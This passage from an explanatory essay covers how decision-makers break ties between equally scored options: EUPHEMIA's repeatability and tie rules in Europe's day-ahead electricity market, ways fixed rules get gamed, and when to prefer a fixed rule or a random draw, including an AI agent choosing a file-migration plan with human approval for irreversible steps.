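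If nobody can agree on a value, the planner can keep the limit and look more closely at the costs that decide it, here those of North and Coast. She should also freeze the costs on a date announced beforehand and publish how the result would change if they were slightly different.

### The European day-ahead electricity market

Europe's day-ahead electricity market uses fixed tie-breaks. Buyers and sellers submit orders by noon for the following day, and an algorithm called EUPHEMIA selects which orders to accept and sets a price for each zone. It tries to maximize economic surplus, which is the gain to buyers and sellers plus the income from moving power between zones with different prices. Many orders are all-or-nothing and cover several hours, so the algorithm has to search through combinations of orders and may not find the best one in time.

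Article 38 of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1222* (2015) requires the price coupling algorithm to be "repeatable and scalable". ACER, the EU agency through which national energy regulators cooperate, defines a repeatable algorithm in its *Methodology for the price coupling algorithm, the continuous trading matching algorithm* (2024) as one that gives the same result on the same hardware and software after the same number of iterations. Under this definition, two runs that last the same number of minutes can give different results.

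Even under those conditions, ACER tolerates some differences. EUPHEMIA searches with several threads that run at the same time, and ACER says that requiring full repeatability would drastically reduce the benefits of doing so. ACER's *Algorithm monitoring methodology for single day-ahead coupling* (2024) measures the differences by comparing prices and accepted quantities in the last solution that two runs have in common. The main methodology cites a paragraph of this document for the thresholds, but that paragraph contains no figures. But if a regulator asks about a particular past day, the exchanges must be able to reproduce that day's result in full.

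PCR PXs' *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024) describes how the power exchanges keep runs of the algorithm consistent. The threads measure time by how much computing they have done instead of in seconds. They also wait for one another at set points, so a busy processor doesn't change the order in which they share results.

When two solutions have the same economic surplus, ACER's methodology requires the one with the larger traded volume. ACER's *Common set of requirements for the price coupling algorithm* (2024) adds that fixed rules must settle any remaining ties, that the system must log those choices, and that the result must always be unique. For example, if a range of prices fits the accepted orders, EUPHEMIA takes the prices closest to the middle of the range, measured by squared distance.

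When two sellers in the same zone submit identical all-or-nothing orders and the market has room for only one, EUPHEMIA selects the order with the earlier time of last modification. If the times are the same and the zone has a single exchange, the lowest order number wins for some types of order. That rule would be unfair in a zone with several exchanges, because each numbers its own orders, and the exchange with the lower numbers would win every time. In those zones, EUPHEMIA instead compares hashes calculated from each order's details. PCR PXs call this "repeatable randomness". It favours no exchange, but the same orders always produce the same winner.

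These tie rules use no randomness, but the result can still depend on how fast the computer runs. The search normally stops at a time limit, and the best valid solution found by then becomes official. A computer that happens to run faster may find one more solution, with a slightly larger surplus and different winners. The step that calculates flows between zones also switches to a simpler method if it takes too long, and the exchanges acknowledge that this switch isn't repeatable.

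The 2024 description gives a time limit of 12 minutes, which is out of date. The *MCCG supporting document* from the NEMO Committee, which represents Europe's electricity market operators, puts the calculation time at 17 minutes until 30 September 2025 and 30 minutes from 1 October. The committee also reports that 1 October was the first delivery day with 15-minute trading periods in every zone.

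In theory the market has no slack, because a solution with one euro more surplus always wins, but in practice the time limit creates slack of unknown size. ACER's check for this, which any planner could copy, is to run the same day again with extra minutes and record how much the surplus improves.

The market rules also put fairness above total surplus in one situation. If a shortage drives prices to the maximum in several zones, the zones that have agreed to share the shortage cut similar proportions of their buyers' orders. ACER accepts that this may reduce total surplus. A planner can likewise put a fairness requirement above cost if she thinks fairness is too important to leave to a tie-break.

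The rules on repeatability seem unlikely to change soon. HUPX (2025), the Hungarian power exchange, linked to what appears to be the same description of EUPHEMIA a year after its release. ACER (2026) has since received a proposal from the market operators to amend the methodology. The Greek news report *Σχεδόν 70% πάνω από τα προ κρίσης επίπεδα οι λιανικές τιμές* (iEnergeia.gr) describes changes to intraday auctions and to the deadline for publishing day-ahead results, and says ACER is expected to decide by 21 January 2027. A marked-up text on ACER's website does not change the introductory passages on repeatability.

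### How fixed rules go wrong

A fixed rule can make the same people lose every time, as when a solver always leaves out the same one of five interchangeable power stations. If the operator rotates the exclusion instead, each station sits out 73 days a year and every owner earns the same. With a daily draw, some stations could sit out more days than others by chance.

Simple rotation works less well if some days are worth much more than others, or if different stations tie on different days. The operator can then record how much each owner has lost through ties and settle the next tie in favour of the one who has lost most. A council that places power lines can similarly add a criterion that counts the lines each valley already has.

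People can also predict a fixed rule and exploit it. In Europe's continuous intraday market, ACER requires orders at the same price to be executed in order of arrival, which gives traders a reason to spend money on speed. If a planner chooses between two routes by picking the one with fewer households, a landowner might convert her barns into flats to move the line towards her neighbour. The planner can prevent this by counting households as they stood on a date before she announced the rule.

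A cut-off date doesn't help if an opponent can respond to the choice itself. Suppose a security team can visit one of ten substations each night. A saboteur who knows the team's timetable can always avoid it, but if the team draws the site by lot and keeps the result secret until it arrives, he has a one in ten chance of meeting the team wherever he goes.

Criteria are also easy to pick with a winner in mind. Every route in the five-route example wins under some rule that sounds reasonable:

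| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Coast |
| Lowest cost in the worst scenario, with no tolerance | Ridge |
| Worst scenario first, with a €10 million tolerance | River |
| Least unrecoverable money first | Plain |
| Fewest households first | North |

The remedy is to adopt the order of the criteria, the tolerances and the data sources before anyone has estimated the costs. If the criteria must stay secret until bids close, the planner can lodge a cryptographic commitment to them. Afterwards she can publish the winner under every ordering. The three criteria in the example have six orderings, and River, Plain and North each win under two of them. Readers would see that the ordering decided the winner and could ask the council to defend its choice of ordering.

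A rule that breaks the last ties by list order benefits whoever numbers the list. In an example from PCR PXs, orders carry a priority number. Two sellers each offer 100 megawatt-hours at €30, and buyers want 120. The seller with priority number 1 sells all 100, and the other sells 20.

Ranking plans by a published hash of their descriptions takes this power away from the person who numbers them, but it may give it to the sponsors. A sponsor who can vary a trivial detail can try many versions in private and submit the one with the lowest hash. Against four rival plans, a sponsor who tries m versions has an m/(m + 4) chance of winning, or 99.6% with 1,000 versions. The planner can stop this by mixing a public random value into each hash after the list closes, as in the earlier ticket method. The last step is then a draw with equal odds, but it decides only between plans that her criteria could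 not separate.

### Choosing between a fixed rule and a draw

The table below applies six questions to three kinds of decision. A planner shouldn't simply count the answers, because one strong reason can outweigh several weak ones.

| Question | If yes, prefer | Transmission plan | Daily dispatch | AI agent's choice of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the choice one-off, costly or hard to reverse? | Fixed rule | Yes | No | Sometimes |
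| Can the planner measure differences that matter besides the score? | Fixed rule | Yes | Not between identical offers | Often |
| Does she owe people a reason for this particular choice? | Fixed rule | Yes | Usually only for the general rule | Sometimes |
| Does hidden error track the score, while sparing most eligible plans? | Draw | Possibly | Rarely | Quite possibly |
| Can an adversary profit by predicting the choice? | Draw | Less so once the data are frozen | Sometimes | Yes, if outsiders can influence its options |
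| Do people with equal claims face the same choice repeatedly? | Draw or rotation | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |

For a transmission plan, the fixed rule is usually better. The line will stand for decades, the routes differ in ways the planner can measure, and the people beside it will want to know why she chose their valley. If she suspects that the cheapest plan only looks cheapest because of a gap in the model, she has time to test the leading plans in a more detailed model. She needs chance only if several routes remain after she has applied all her criteria, and she can then pick one using a hash with a public random value.

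In a daily dispatch, the operator should rank schedules strictly by cost and use rotation or a draw only for exact ties, because the cost of even a small slack adds up. Rotation shares the losses more evenly than a draw if the same units tie repeatedly. A draw is better if owners could profit from knowing whose turn it is.

Whether an AI agent should break ties by a fixed rule or at random depends on what the plans could damage and where the list of plans came from. Suppose an agent has to move a company's files to a new system and finds 50 plans with nearly equal scores. Some save a few minutes by deleting the old copies before anyone has checked the new ones. A fixed rule should first remove every plan that the company couldn't undo, and require a person's approval if none remain. It can then favour the plans that change the least and need the fewest permissions.

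A random draw among the remaining plans can add protection if those plans come from a trusted source, such as a record of how experienced administrators have moved files before. If the agent produced all 50 plans by optimizing the same score, they may share the same mistake, and a draw would not avoid it. The company should supply the random value, and the agent should draw once for the whole plan rather than at every step.
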